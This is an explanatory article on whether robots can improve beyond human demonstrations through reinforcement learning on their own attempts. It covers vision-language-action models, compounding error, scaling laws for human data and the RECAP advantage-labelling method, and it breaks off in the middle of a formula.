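# Can robots' own experience, used through reinforcement learning, scale beyond human demonstrations?

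## What would it mean for robots to learn from their own experience?

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's behaviour from data instead of programming it by hand. There are two main methods. In imitation learning, people perform a task, usually by steering the robot themselves, and a neural network learns to reproduce what they did. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task on its own, each attempt is scored, and training makes the network more likely to repeat what scored well. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Levine said that most robotic learning systems still rely mainly on human demonstrations.

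A robot that learns from its own experience uses reinforcement learning for at least part of its training. Its data include recordings made while the network, rather than a person, controlled the arms. Researchers call these recordings autonomous data, and they contain both failures and successes.

### Learning by copying

Most of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and output robot movements. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) trace one major class of VLAs to a merger of two lines of work. One produced vision-language models, which learn from images and text on the internet and can, for instance, find the collar in a photograph of a shirt. The other produced networks that learn to generate movement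 from demonstrations.

Designs differ in how they turn words into motion. OpenVLA, one of the earlier models, reuses the output symbols of its language model to encode movement. It uses seven symbols for each time step, three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. Later designs add a separate module for movement, called the action expert. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attaches an action expert with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a vision-language model with 3 billion.

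A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes teleoperation, in which a person moves a set of controls, the robot follows, and a computer records the robot's state and camera images from moment to moment. Some groups instead have people use hand-held grippers that record the same kind of movement. Training on these recordings is called behaviour cloning. The network receives one moment from a recording and predicts the movements that come next, for example as joint angles. The training program measures how far the prediction is from the recorded movements and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. Black and colleagues ran this kind of training on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. The training doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, for example whether a shirt ended up folded, so matching a clumsy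 movement counts as much as matching a skilful one.

VLAs usually predict a whole action chunk, a short run of future commands, instead of one command at a time. Black and colleagues use chunks of 50 commands, which cover one second of movement at 50 commands a second. The robot can look again and replan before it finishes a chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters that, on one benchmark, predicts 16 commands at a time and replans after eight.

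The other detail is flow matching, a common way to generate a chunk. People fold shirts in more than one way, and a network that averaged "left sleeve first" with "right sleeve first" would send the gripper to the middle of the shirt and miss both sleeves. Flow matching avoids this averaging. During training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk *A* and a chunk of random noise *ε*, and mixes them as (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*, with *τ* between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a new chunk, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in a few small steps (four for *ScaleVLA*, ten for Black and colleagues). Different noise can lead to different, equally sensible folds. However, such a network does not readily give the probability of a particular action, which many standard reinforcement learning methods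 need.

### Learning from a score: the shirt

In *π∗0.6*, for example, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give a two-armed robot 200 seconds to fold an orange T-shirt that starts flat on a table. The robot must fold it correctly, with the collar facing up.

The policy, here the VLA itself, is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. A rollout is one attempt at folding the shirt, recorded from start to end. The reward is the score, and it alone specifies the robot's goal. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines "what" an agent should do and the learning algorithm determines "how". Amin and colleagues used a simple reward: each time step subtracts one point, a successful finish subtracts nothing further, and a failure subtracts a large penalty, so a quick fold scores higher than a slow one and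 any successful fold scores higher than a failure. A person judges at the end whether the attempt succeeded.

When a long attempt is judged only once, at the end, it is hard to tell which action caused the result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. If the collar ends up face down, the last fold may have been perfect and the fault may lie in a grasp two minutes earlier. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the same work, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives an example from coffee making. A robot struggles to insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, because the robot picked it up at the wrong angle much earlier.

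The usual remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of how well the rest of an attempt will go. Amin and colleagues train theirs on recorded attempts. For each moment in a successful recording, the network learns to predict minus the number of steps that remained until the shirt was folded. For a failed recording, it learns to predict a large negative number. After enough examples, it can estimate how much work is left on a half-folded shirt that wasn't in the recordings.

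A value function makes it possible to grade individual actions by their advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. In an invented example where each step lasts one second (the real robot takes fifty steps a second), the sleeves are folded in and the policy needs another 60 seconds on average to finish, so the value is −60. Over the next ten seconds the robot folds the hem up cleanly, and the new situation has a value of −40. The advantage is the reward collected, plus the new value, minus the old one: −10 − 40 + 60 = +10. The move saved ten seconds compared with the average. If the hem had slipped and left a crumpled shirt with a value of −80, the advantage would have been −10 − 80 + 60 = −30. The slip itself gets that negative score, whatever happened later in the attempt.

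Before the robot acts, a critic makes a related estimate of how well the attempt will go if the robot takes a particular action. This lets the robot compare two possible grasps without trying both. Subtracting the value of the situation from the critic's estimate again gives the advantage, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it. These estimates don't change the robot's behavior until a further step, policy extraction, uses them to improve the policy. RECAP, the method of Amin and colleagues, does this by giving the VLA an input during training that indicates whether each action had a good advantage.

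It also matters which policy produced the data. Say the robot practises all week and its policy improves every night. Levine and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. On-policy learning updates Friday's policy with Friday's rollouts only. Off-policy learning stores everything since Monday and trains on all of it. Offline learning uses a fixed collection, with no new attempts until training is over. Reusing old rollouts saves time on the robot, but they become outdated. If Monday's policy kept dropping the hem, a value function fitted to Monday's attempts will underestimate the chance of success in situations that Friday's policy handles with ease. And in purely offline learning, if an action looks good only because the data contain so little about it, no new attempt will correct the error during training. Amin and colleagues compromise by collecting a batch of rollouts, retraining on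 the demonstrations and all the batches so far, and repeating. Their value function therefore describes a mix of human operators and past policies. They acknowledge that a critic built for off-policy data would in principle do better, but they chose the simpler estimate because it proved reliable.

### What each signal can teach

A demonstration provides far more information than a reward for an attempt of the same length. At 50 commands a second, a person who folds the shirt in 90 seconds records 4,500 commands, each of which shows the robot what to do next. The reward for the same attempt indicates only that the shirt was folded in 90 seconds, with no information about how to do better.

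A demonstration covers only what the person did, in the situations the person got into, whereas a reward can score any attempt. If a robot folding a shirt happens on a way of flicking the hem that saves five seconds, its score improves even though no operator ever moved like that. The reward can also score how the robot handles a half-twisted shirt that only its own mistakes would produce. Copying cannot exploit this experience. Physical Intelligence points out that a policy trained to copy its own past attempts learns to repeat its own mistakes. Something has to mark which parts were worth repeating. A human can do some of that marking through an intervention, taking over partway through an attempt to correct the robot. The correction is a small demonstration that starts from the robot's error.

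Reward is a weak signal at the start of learning. A robot that moves at random will never fold a shirt, so all of its attempts score as failures, and reinforcement learning has no better attempts to reinforce. Imitation solves this problem. A policy that already folds the shirt half the time produces both successes and failures, and reinforcement learning can use the difference between them. Imitation and reward can therefore work together, and the current dispute is about how much reward can add after imitation.

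### Why language models had it easier

The plan to train robots first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning comes from language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a November 2026 essay, robot-learning researcher Kyle Vedder recounts that developers first trained models to predict the next word of text from the web, then of more carefully chosen text. From about 2024, he writes, they turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model works through a mathematics or programming problem and receives a score for its answer. Most training computation now goes into this stage.

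The first stage was possible because a language model's action is to write the next word, and luckily every existing page of text already records someone doing that. Potter puts the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. No comparable stock of robot actions exists. A useful robot recording must pair camera images with the commands that moved the motors, and until recently hardly anyone had a reason to make one. Videos of people folding laundry are plentiful, but they show only how the hands look, not the commands that move them. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) counted about 35,000 years of video on YouTube and judged that nobody could yet recover precise finger and object motion from it.

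Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, compared with roughly one year for the largest robot dataset then reported. The one-year figure is out of date. In April 2026 The Robot Report wrote that the startup Generalist AI had trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data, or about 57 years, which is still less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Recordings from actual robots are also scarcer than such totals suggest. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on 100,000 hours of movement recorded without a robot, and collected just over 7,200 hours of its own data on real robots.

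Reinforcement learning is appealing partly because robots would generate data by working, which would be one way out of this shortage, and partly because it could improve their performance. *RL for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a set of lecture slides from Stanford's CS 224R, notes that VLAs trained by imitation often level off at around 80% success, while robots that act without supervision often need 99% or more. The slides draw the parallel with language models and describe this as a natural problem for reinforcement learning.

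The parallel between language models and robots is imperfect. A language model can make many attempts at once on ordinary computers, and a program can check its answer to a sum. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's attempt takes time, equipment and often human supervision, and that a failure can break something. Vedder agrees that imitation alone will not be enough, but expects most of the practice to happen in simulators.

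### Three claims

"Robots can learn from their own experience" can mean at least three things, some much more ambitious than others. Later sections test them in the order given here.

The most modest claim, about reliability, is that practice improves the practised task. Evidence for it would compare the same robot folding the same kinds of shirt, under the same rules for success, before and after practice. Either the success rate or the throughput should rise. Throughput is the number of successful folds per hour, so it also captures speed. Even then, the improvement might come from having more data of any kind. A strict test would therefore include a comparison model that received extra demonstrations instead of practice and took about as much human labour.

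The transfer claim is that practice on some tasks improves performance on others. Suppose a robot practises only on shirts. If it then folds towels better than it did before the shirt practice, with no towel data added in between, the practice has transferred. The earlier baseline is essential because a VLA may handle a new object thanks to what it learned from web data rather than from practice. A robot may also cope with one aspect of a new object but not another. Gao and colleagues remark that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it. Some tests of transfer are stronger than others. A shirt in another colour is a weak test, a towel is a better one, and a cardboard box is stronger still.

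The general-model claim is that pooled experience from many robots and many tasks improves a single model meant to do everything. This is the claim that, if true, would change how the field gets its data. Testing it requires training the model twice, with and without the pooled rollouts, and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. The version with the rollouts should do better across a broad set of tasks, including some that no robot practised, and its lead should widen as the pool grows. A weaker result can look similar. A network trained on rollouts from ten specialists, each tuned for one task, may perform all ten tasks well. This is convenient, but it only combines ten reliability results in one model.

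Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to "define new behaviors" and autonomous experience to "perfect" them. This requires only that experience make robots more reliable at tasks people have demonstrated, and people would still have to demonstrate each new task. The company also calls autonomous experience potentially the largest source of data. For a general model, the amount of that data matters only if attempts at one task help it learn others.

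## How far can human demonstrations take a robot model?

The argument that imitation can only take robots so far rests on three premises: small errors add up over a long task, a robot is rarely faster or more dexterous than the person it imitates, and every hour of teleoperation occupies both a robot and an operator. All three are harder to defend than they were a few years ago, especially the last, because people now record enormous numbers of demonstrations without using a robot.

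### Small errors over a long task

Suppose a robot takes five minutes to clear a table and makes a decision every half second, or 600 decisions in all. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the attempt, the robot will succeed about 55% of the time (0.999^600) and fail almost half its attempts, even though 99.9% of its decisions avoid such an error. To succeed 95% of the time, it has to cut the chance of a fatal error to about 0.0085% per decision, or one in 12,000. To succeed 99% of the time, it has to cut that chance to about one in 60,000.

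The sum underestimates success because it treats every error as fatal. A robot that drops a fork can often pick it up again. If it could repair nine errors out of ten, the same 0.1% error rate would give about 94% success. Recovery therefore matters a great deal, but behaviour cloning tends not to teach it, because an operator who never drops the fork never records how to retrieve it from between two plates. When the robot drops it, the camera images no longer resemble the training data, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further into situations it has no examples of. Researchers call this compounding error.

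In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad it can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let *T* be the number of decisions, and let *ε* be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost of an attempt. Then

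*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*.

The bound has one factor of *T* because an error can happen at any step, and another because an error can spoil all the steps after it. With 600 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 360 spoiled steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the number of spoiled steps does grow this way.

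The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations and then controls the robot. For every situation the robot gets into, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. These situations and actions are added to the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The dataset now includes situations that the policy itself caused, such as the fork between the plates.

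DAgger's bound is *J*(expert) + *uTε*, plus a constant, where *ε* is the error rate in the situations the policies reach during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover in ten steps, *u* is 10, and the 360 spoiled steps fall to about 6 for the same error rate. If the error smashes a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, in which case DAgger has no advantage. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches when Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Labelling is awkward on a real arm, because a person has to specify movements for a situation they are only watching. Interventions produce similar data more naturally.

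Compounding error is a good reason to let the robot act during training, but it doesn't show that the robot needs a reward. DAgger, for example, addresses compounding error without using one.

Two more recent results changed the picture, in opposite directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth belongs to a particular way of doing and analysing behaviour cloning, and that imitation in general can avoid it. Their version uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a recording, these penalties measure how much probability the network gives to the whole demonstration. That makes it possible to bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, instead of counting errors step by step. For an expert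 who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most of the order of

*R* log|Π| / *n*,

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the reward is a single point for a cleared table, a ten-minute task needs no more demonstrations than a one-minute task.

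This is compatible with the calculation about 600 decisions, which held the error rate per decision fixed. A longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per decision can fall fast enough to compensate as tasks get longer. This requires one set of parameters to handle every step, as in a VLA. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between copy and expert did not grow with the length of the task. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, querying the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on their method. However, they think such queries probably help in practice, for reasons the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

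One of those assumptions is that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly. A language model can pick exactly the word a person picked, but a joint angle is a real number, so the prediction will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the kind of accuracy Foster and colleagues rely on is out of reach for such actions. They show that this can matter a great deal, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves and the expert's behaviour is smooth and never random. For some problems of this type, any imitator that is also smooth and non-random makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

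The proof sets up two possible worlds, with different physics and different experts, that no one could tell apart from the available recordings. Any policy that copies the expert closely destabilises one of the two, and in that world small errors grow at every step. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't copy the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, a plain network trained on squared error drifted badly. Sending no commands produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy.

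The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, so adding rewards to a fixed set of demonstrations does not solve the problem. Current VLAs already use two of the three remedies. In the simulations, a diffusion policy (a close relative of flow matching) drifted less than the plain network, and running chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. The third remedy is to collect demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, in which case even simple behaviour cloning avoids the problem. This spread matters most for systems that don't settle by themselves, such as a humanoid keeping its balance, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove that policy design alone is not enough for such systems.

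Robots may still learn long tasks by imitation, but the main danger is narrow data. A team can widen its data by starting demonstrations from messy situations, by letting the robot create those situations, or by recording enough ordinary human activity to include fumbles and corrections.

### Speed and touch

All of these bounds measure how far the policy falls short of the expert, so closing the gap completely only makes the robot as good as the person was when recording the demonstrations. People perform worse when steering a robot than when doing the task themselves. Potter notes that teleoperators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate manipulation hard to record well. When Generalist announced its *GEN-1* model in April 2026, it blamed missing force feedback, control delays and poor visibility for recordings that are slower and less fluid than natural movement.

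Playing the recordings back faster has limited benefit. Generalist explains that at higher speeds momentum matters more, friction behaves differently and camera images blur. A box flap that folds under a slow push may spring back under a quick one, and a network trained on slow recordings has no examples of that. A team could also train on only its fastest demonstrations to get a robot that beats its average operator, but this already requires scoring attempts, and the best recordings still limit the robot's speed.

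Much of this premise, though, is about teleoperation rather than people. Someone using a hand-held gripper feels the object through the tool and moves at close to normal speed. Stulp and colleagues list touch feedback and portability among the advantages of hand-held grippers. As drawbacks, they note that these devices can record only tasks that a simple gripper can do, and that a robot arm can't always reproduce the motion. Motion-capture gloves record finger movements, but someone then has to translate those into movements for a robot hand. What the person feels also may not reach the network. The network that Xiaomi trained on hand-held recordings receives camera images, an instruction and the robot's own position, so it can learn how hard to squeeze only from what squeezing looks like.

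GEN-1 worked faster than its demonstrations. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, where two earlier models took about 34 seconds on identical boxes, and it packs a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor. Its developer, Generalist, attributes the speed to several things, including a new way of running the network, training data of people moving quickly, and reinforcement learning from the model's own experience. Generalist doesn't separate these contributions, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone can make a robot faster than its demonstrators. If anything, the use of reinforcement learning makes the result slight evidence against that.

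### What a teleoperated hour takes

Teleoperation records only movements the robot can make, but the recordings are hard to produce in large quantities. Potter considers expense probably the biggest drawback, since each hour needs a robot and a person to steer it, and understands that only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. Some companies run halls full of people who do nothing but teleoperate robots. The problem is worse for humanoids, because the operator has to guide a whole walking body through each demonstration.

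A full-time operator works about 2,000 hours a year. Collecting 500,000 hours of teleoperation in a year, as much data as Generalist used for GEN-1, would take 250 robots and 250 operators if every hour were usable, or 750 of each if only a third were. A large company could afford that. Goldberg estimates that 100,000 years of material goes into a large vision-language model. Collecting that much in a year would take around 440,000 robots with an operator each, even if every hour were usable, and no company is going to do that.

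Counting hours also overstates the value of the data. Xiaomi argues that teleoperated data tend to be repetitive and to cover few tasks and places, as one would expect if the robots stay in the building where the operators work. In *GEN-0*, described below, Generalist found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than their volume, so an extra thousand hours at the same table may add little.

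### Demonstrations without a robot

The strongest reply to these objections is to record demonstrations without a robot, using hand-held grippers that cost far less and can be used wherever people go. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings came from such devices in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops and factories. That was too much to label by hand, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into clips of equal length and had a vision-language model describe what changed in each one. This took about two weeks. The network learned to produce the movement that leads from the current scene to the described one. A second stage of training, on about 10,000 hours of mostly real-robot data, taught it to move robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

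To test whether the hand-held data helped, Xiaomi trained versions of its model on different amounts of it, gave them all the same second stage of training, and tested them in rooms and on objects they had not encountered. The four tasks, all of which appeared in the second-stage data, were storing shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table, and tidying a sofa. Because computation was limited, these comparisons used at most about 20,000 hours of hand-held data, a fifth of the full collection.

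| Hand-held data | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

Xiaomi reasonably concludes that there is no sign of saturation, but the failure column shows the pace of improvement more clearly. From 2,500 hours upwards, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If that continued, success would reach about 85% with the full 100,000 hours, 95% with around 4 million and 99% with around 800 million. This is a rough extrapolation from three points on four tasks, and the true slope could easily be different. But it suggests that broad human data are much better at making a robot fairly competent in a new kitchen than at making it dependable there. A larger network also helps, as the 10-billion-parameter version reached 79% with the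 same 20,000 hours.

Robot models usually become dependable at a task through demonstrations of that task. Xiaomi fine-tuned its model on four new tasks, such as refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. With about nine hours of demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 75% of the time, against 40% for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. That lead is large enough to take seriously. Four times as many demonstrations raised the success rate to 85%, but the benefit of the extra hours is harder to judge. With ten trials per task, the rise amounts to four more successes in forty attempts, and the score on the printer task fell from 70% to 60%.

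Generalist has taken the same approach further. Its base models train on recordings from cheap wearable devices and contain no robot data. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described training on 270,000 hours, with more than 10,000 new hours arriving each week. It also reported a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model improves with more data:

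*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^*α*.

*L* is the error in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks after fine-tuning, *D* is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and *D*c and *α* are constants fitted to the results. Under such a law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If *α* were 0.1, each doubling would remove about 7%. A company can use the law to estimate how much data it would need to reach a target before paying for that data. Each further cut of the same percentage takes twice as much new data as the one before.

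The newest model in the series can attempt a task from a single demonstration, without further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a network with a 30-second memory, into which a person can insert one recording of the task, 3 to 12 seconds long. Over ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations raised that to 83%. Generalist says it did not train the model to learn from a single recording, and it describes the tasks as simple and short.

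These numbers weaken the objection that people must laboriously demonstrate every new task, since a few minutes of demonstration is little work. But the success rates are still far below what unsupervised work needs, and tests on short tasks don't show how errors accumulate over longer ones. At 83% per task, a job of five such tasks in a row would succeed about 39% of the time, unless the robot noticed its failures and tried again.

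### First-person video

Hand-held grippers still require people to work with a gripper, whereas a body-mounted camera leaves their hands free. *λ0* (Alibaba, 2026) describes 500 hours of recordings of people carrying, cleaning and tidying in everyday places with a camera mounted at the neck. A headset and body trackers recorded how their bodies moved, and software reconstructed their fingers from the images. The collectors were given only a general activity, so the recordings vary in route, posture and grip, and include corrections people made as they worked. Demonstrations need this kind of variation, according to Simchowitz and colleagues' theory.

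To make such a recording useful to a robot, software replaces the person's forearms in each image with drawn robot arms. It then adjusts the motion, first for the robot's height, then for its joints, and finally for how its controller behaves in simulated runs. In a test on 50 tasks, the last two adjustments cut the average error in hand position from 17 centimetres to just under 4, which is accurate enough for carrying a basket but not for fastening a button.

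Alibaba trained a humanoid using only human demonstrations of the target tasks. On average, it got 52% of the way through tasks that combined body and hand movement, and 76% of the way through tasks that involved walking longer distances. Alibaba also tested mixtures of human and robot data, keeping the robot demonstrations the same and varying the amount of whole-body human data. Average progress rose steadily from 59.9% with no whole-body human data to 80.4% with the full collection.

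However, a robot gets credit for progress even when it doesn't finish a task, such as when it carries the laundry to the machine but can't open the door. Counting only completed attempts, the full model succeeded 62.5% of the time across four real-world tasks. This was well ahead of the best alternative Alibaba tried, but the model still failed more than a third of the time.

### Does better prediction mean more success?

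Scaling laws for imitation mostly describe prediction error, but customers care about how well a robot performs in use. Theory doesn't guarantee that reducing the first improves the second. In Simchowitz and colleagues' example, a policy makes small errors on the recordings and huge ones in use. Experiments on robots are therefore needed to establish the connection.

So far, experiments at three companies support the idea that more pretraining on human data improves robot models. In Xiaomi's tests, each increase in pretraining data lowered prediction error and raised real-world success. Alibaba found the same pattern in task progress. Generalist compared GEN-0 models on real robots without telling the evaluators which was which, and those with more pretraining succeeded more often after the same 5.6 hours of task-specific training. Each company tested its own models, but their agreement is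 still some evidence because they used different robots and different kinds of human data.

In Xiaomi's experiments, prediction error understated the benefit of a larger network. Enlarging the network reduced prediction error less than adding data did, but going from the smallest network to the largest raised the success rate from 61% to 79%, almost as much as the eightfold increase in data.

Part of the reason is that prediction error compares a model's action with the one a person happened to take. If the person folded the left sleeve first and the model starts with the right, it gets a bad score even if the fold is good. Generalist therefore also uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is low when the actions a model generates fit the human data. Models that did well on both measures tended to do better after further imitation. Models with high prediction error and low divergence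 tended to keep a wider range of plausible actions, and Generalist suggests that this can help later reinforcement learning, presumably because the robot has more actions to choose between. So the best model for imitating people may not be the best one for reinforcement learning, and a team that picks its base model by prediction error alone could make that later learning harder.

### The last few per cent

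Imitation can exceed the plateau of around 80% in Stanford's lecture slides. Generalist reports that GEN-0, with its full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task-specific data, reached 99% at its best in certain cases. That is the best evidence here that imitation alone can reach high reliability, though peak results in selected cases are a poor guide to the typical task. Demonstrating for 550 hours would also take one person about fourteen weeks at forty hours a week.

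Generalist's GEN-1 reached a 99% average success rate at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data per task. The average was 64% for the earlier GEN-0 and 19% without pretraining. Human recordings explain the rise from 19% to 64%, since that comparison is between the same model with and without pretraining. The rise to 99% is harder to explain because GEN-1 combined nearly twice the data with better training methods, corrections from people and reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't show whether demonstrations or the robot's own practice produced the second gain.

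Generalist also shows long runs without human help, including 86 T-shirts and more than 1,800 blocks. Long runs are better evidence than short clips, but the T-shirt run is still limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed on 3.4% of shirts would fold 86 in a row about one time in twenty. The run of blocks is much harder to explain by luck.

A factory result from November 2026 leaves the same uncertainty. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced its most capable VLA to date. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, a humanoid running the model picked metal brackets out of bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines and placed them in order, with 96% success. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, credited the result to a few weeks of post-training and said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to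 the real line. Post-training can mean more demonstrations, reinforcement learning or both, and 宋 doesn't specify which. The companies did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line. At one bracket a minute, 96% success would mean a failure about every 25 minutes.

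## How is a large robot model trained on its own attempts?

After a few days of practice, a team has several hundred rollouts from the same policy, some successful and some not. Plain behaviour cloning on all of them would not improve the policy. Suppose a coffee-making robot picks up the portafilter at a good angle in half of its attempts and a bad angle in the other half. A network trained to predict the actions in all of these attempts will still choose the good angle half the time.

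The general reason takes one line. Let π(*a*|*o*) be the probability that the policy takes action *a* when it observes *o*, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change as the network's parameters vary. Behaviour cloning raises log π for every action in the data. When those actions came from the policy itself, the average push on the parameters is

Σ π(*a*|*o*) ∇log π(*a*|*o*) = ∇ Σ π(*a*|*o*) = ∇1 = 0,

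where the sums run over all possible actions. Probabilities always add up to one, so the pushes cancel, and only sampling noise moves the policy.

Copying only the successful attempts turns imitation into a simple form of reinforcement learning. Say the good angle leads to coffee 90% of the time and the bad angle 30%. Of 100 attempts split evenly between the two, 60 succeed, and 45 of those used the good angle. A network that copies only those 60 will choose the good angle 75% of the time, which raises the success rate from 60% to 75%. Another round raises it to 84%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of practice on up to 96 robots, proves that copying successes moves a policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest, as long as the attempts come from the current policy and each update is small.

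However, the network also copies the bad grasp from the 15 of 60 successes that contain it, and the team throws away five failures that contain the good grasp. Attempts at a task with dozens of steps mix good and bad actions far more thoroughly, so it helps to grade short stretches of each attempt separately.

### RECAP, step by step

RECAP, the method behind π∗0.6, grades the robot's attempts about one second at a time. The policy combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert. Before any practice, Amin and colleagues train it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task. The resulting policy succeeds often enough to be worth improving.

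The robot now attempts the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded (a learned reward model could do this instead). In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. Everything goes into the task's dataset, including the failures and the clumsy stretches before a correction. As in the shirt example, the reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty for failure.

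A separate network, built on a smaller vision-language model of 670 million parameters, learns the value function *V* from these rewards. Amin and colleagues rescale the values by the longest attempt at each task, so that they run from −1 to 0, with 0 meaning finished. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins across that range, and the value is the average of the bins, weighted by probability. If a half-folded shirt usually leads to a quick finish but sometimes to a failure, the network can assign probability to both ends of the range.

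Written as a formula, the advantage over *n* steps is

*A*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ).

During practice *n* is 50, which is one second of movement. For example, in a task on a scale of 1,000 steps, each step subtracts 0.001 from the advantage, so 50 steps subtract 0.05. If the robot folds a sleeve cleanly and the value rises from −0.50 to −0.40 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.40 + 0.50 = +0.05, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it fumbles and the value falls from −0.50 to −0.52, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.52 + 0.50 = −0.07, because the robot used 50 steps and lost another 20 steps' worth of progress.

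Each action is then labeled positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which is usually not zero, and negative otherwise. Amin and colleagues set the threshold for each task so that about 40% of the data from the latest rollouts is labeled positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but worked slowly, they lowered that share to about 10%. With that threshold, even the clean sleeve fold would be labeled negative if more than a tenth of the data had a higher advantage.

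Labels are noisier in real tasks than the example suggests. Two hundred seconds at 50 steps a second is 10,000 steps, so on a scale of that length, one second equals 0.005, the width of a single bin. Many labels are probably wrong, but the method can tolerate this as long as the actions with positive labels are better on average over many thousands of examples.

The calculation isn't applied to human corrections, which always count as positive. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt an attempt. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not have tried, and autonomous rollouts to refine details such as speed.

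Training then uses all the data, good and bad. Just before the network produces its actions, it receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. With *ℓ* for the instruction and *I* for the label, training minimises the average over the dataset of

−log π(*a*|*o*, *ℓ*) − *α* log π(*a*|*I*, *o*, *ℓ*).

The first term trains the network to predict actions without the label, and the second trains it to predict them with the label. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two, although in practice the training program hides the label in 30% of the examples instead. For continuous movements, whose log-probability is hard to compute, the flow-matching error is used instead. The training is ordinary supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning. The fumbled sleeve stays in the data, but the network learns to associate it with the "negative" label.

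On the robot, the label is always "positive". Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

π(*a*|positive, *o*) = π(*a*|*o*) × *P*(positive|*a*, *o*) / *P*(positive|*o*).

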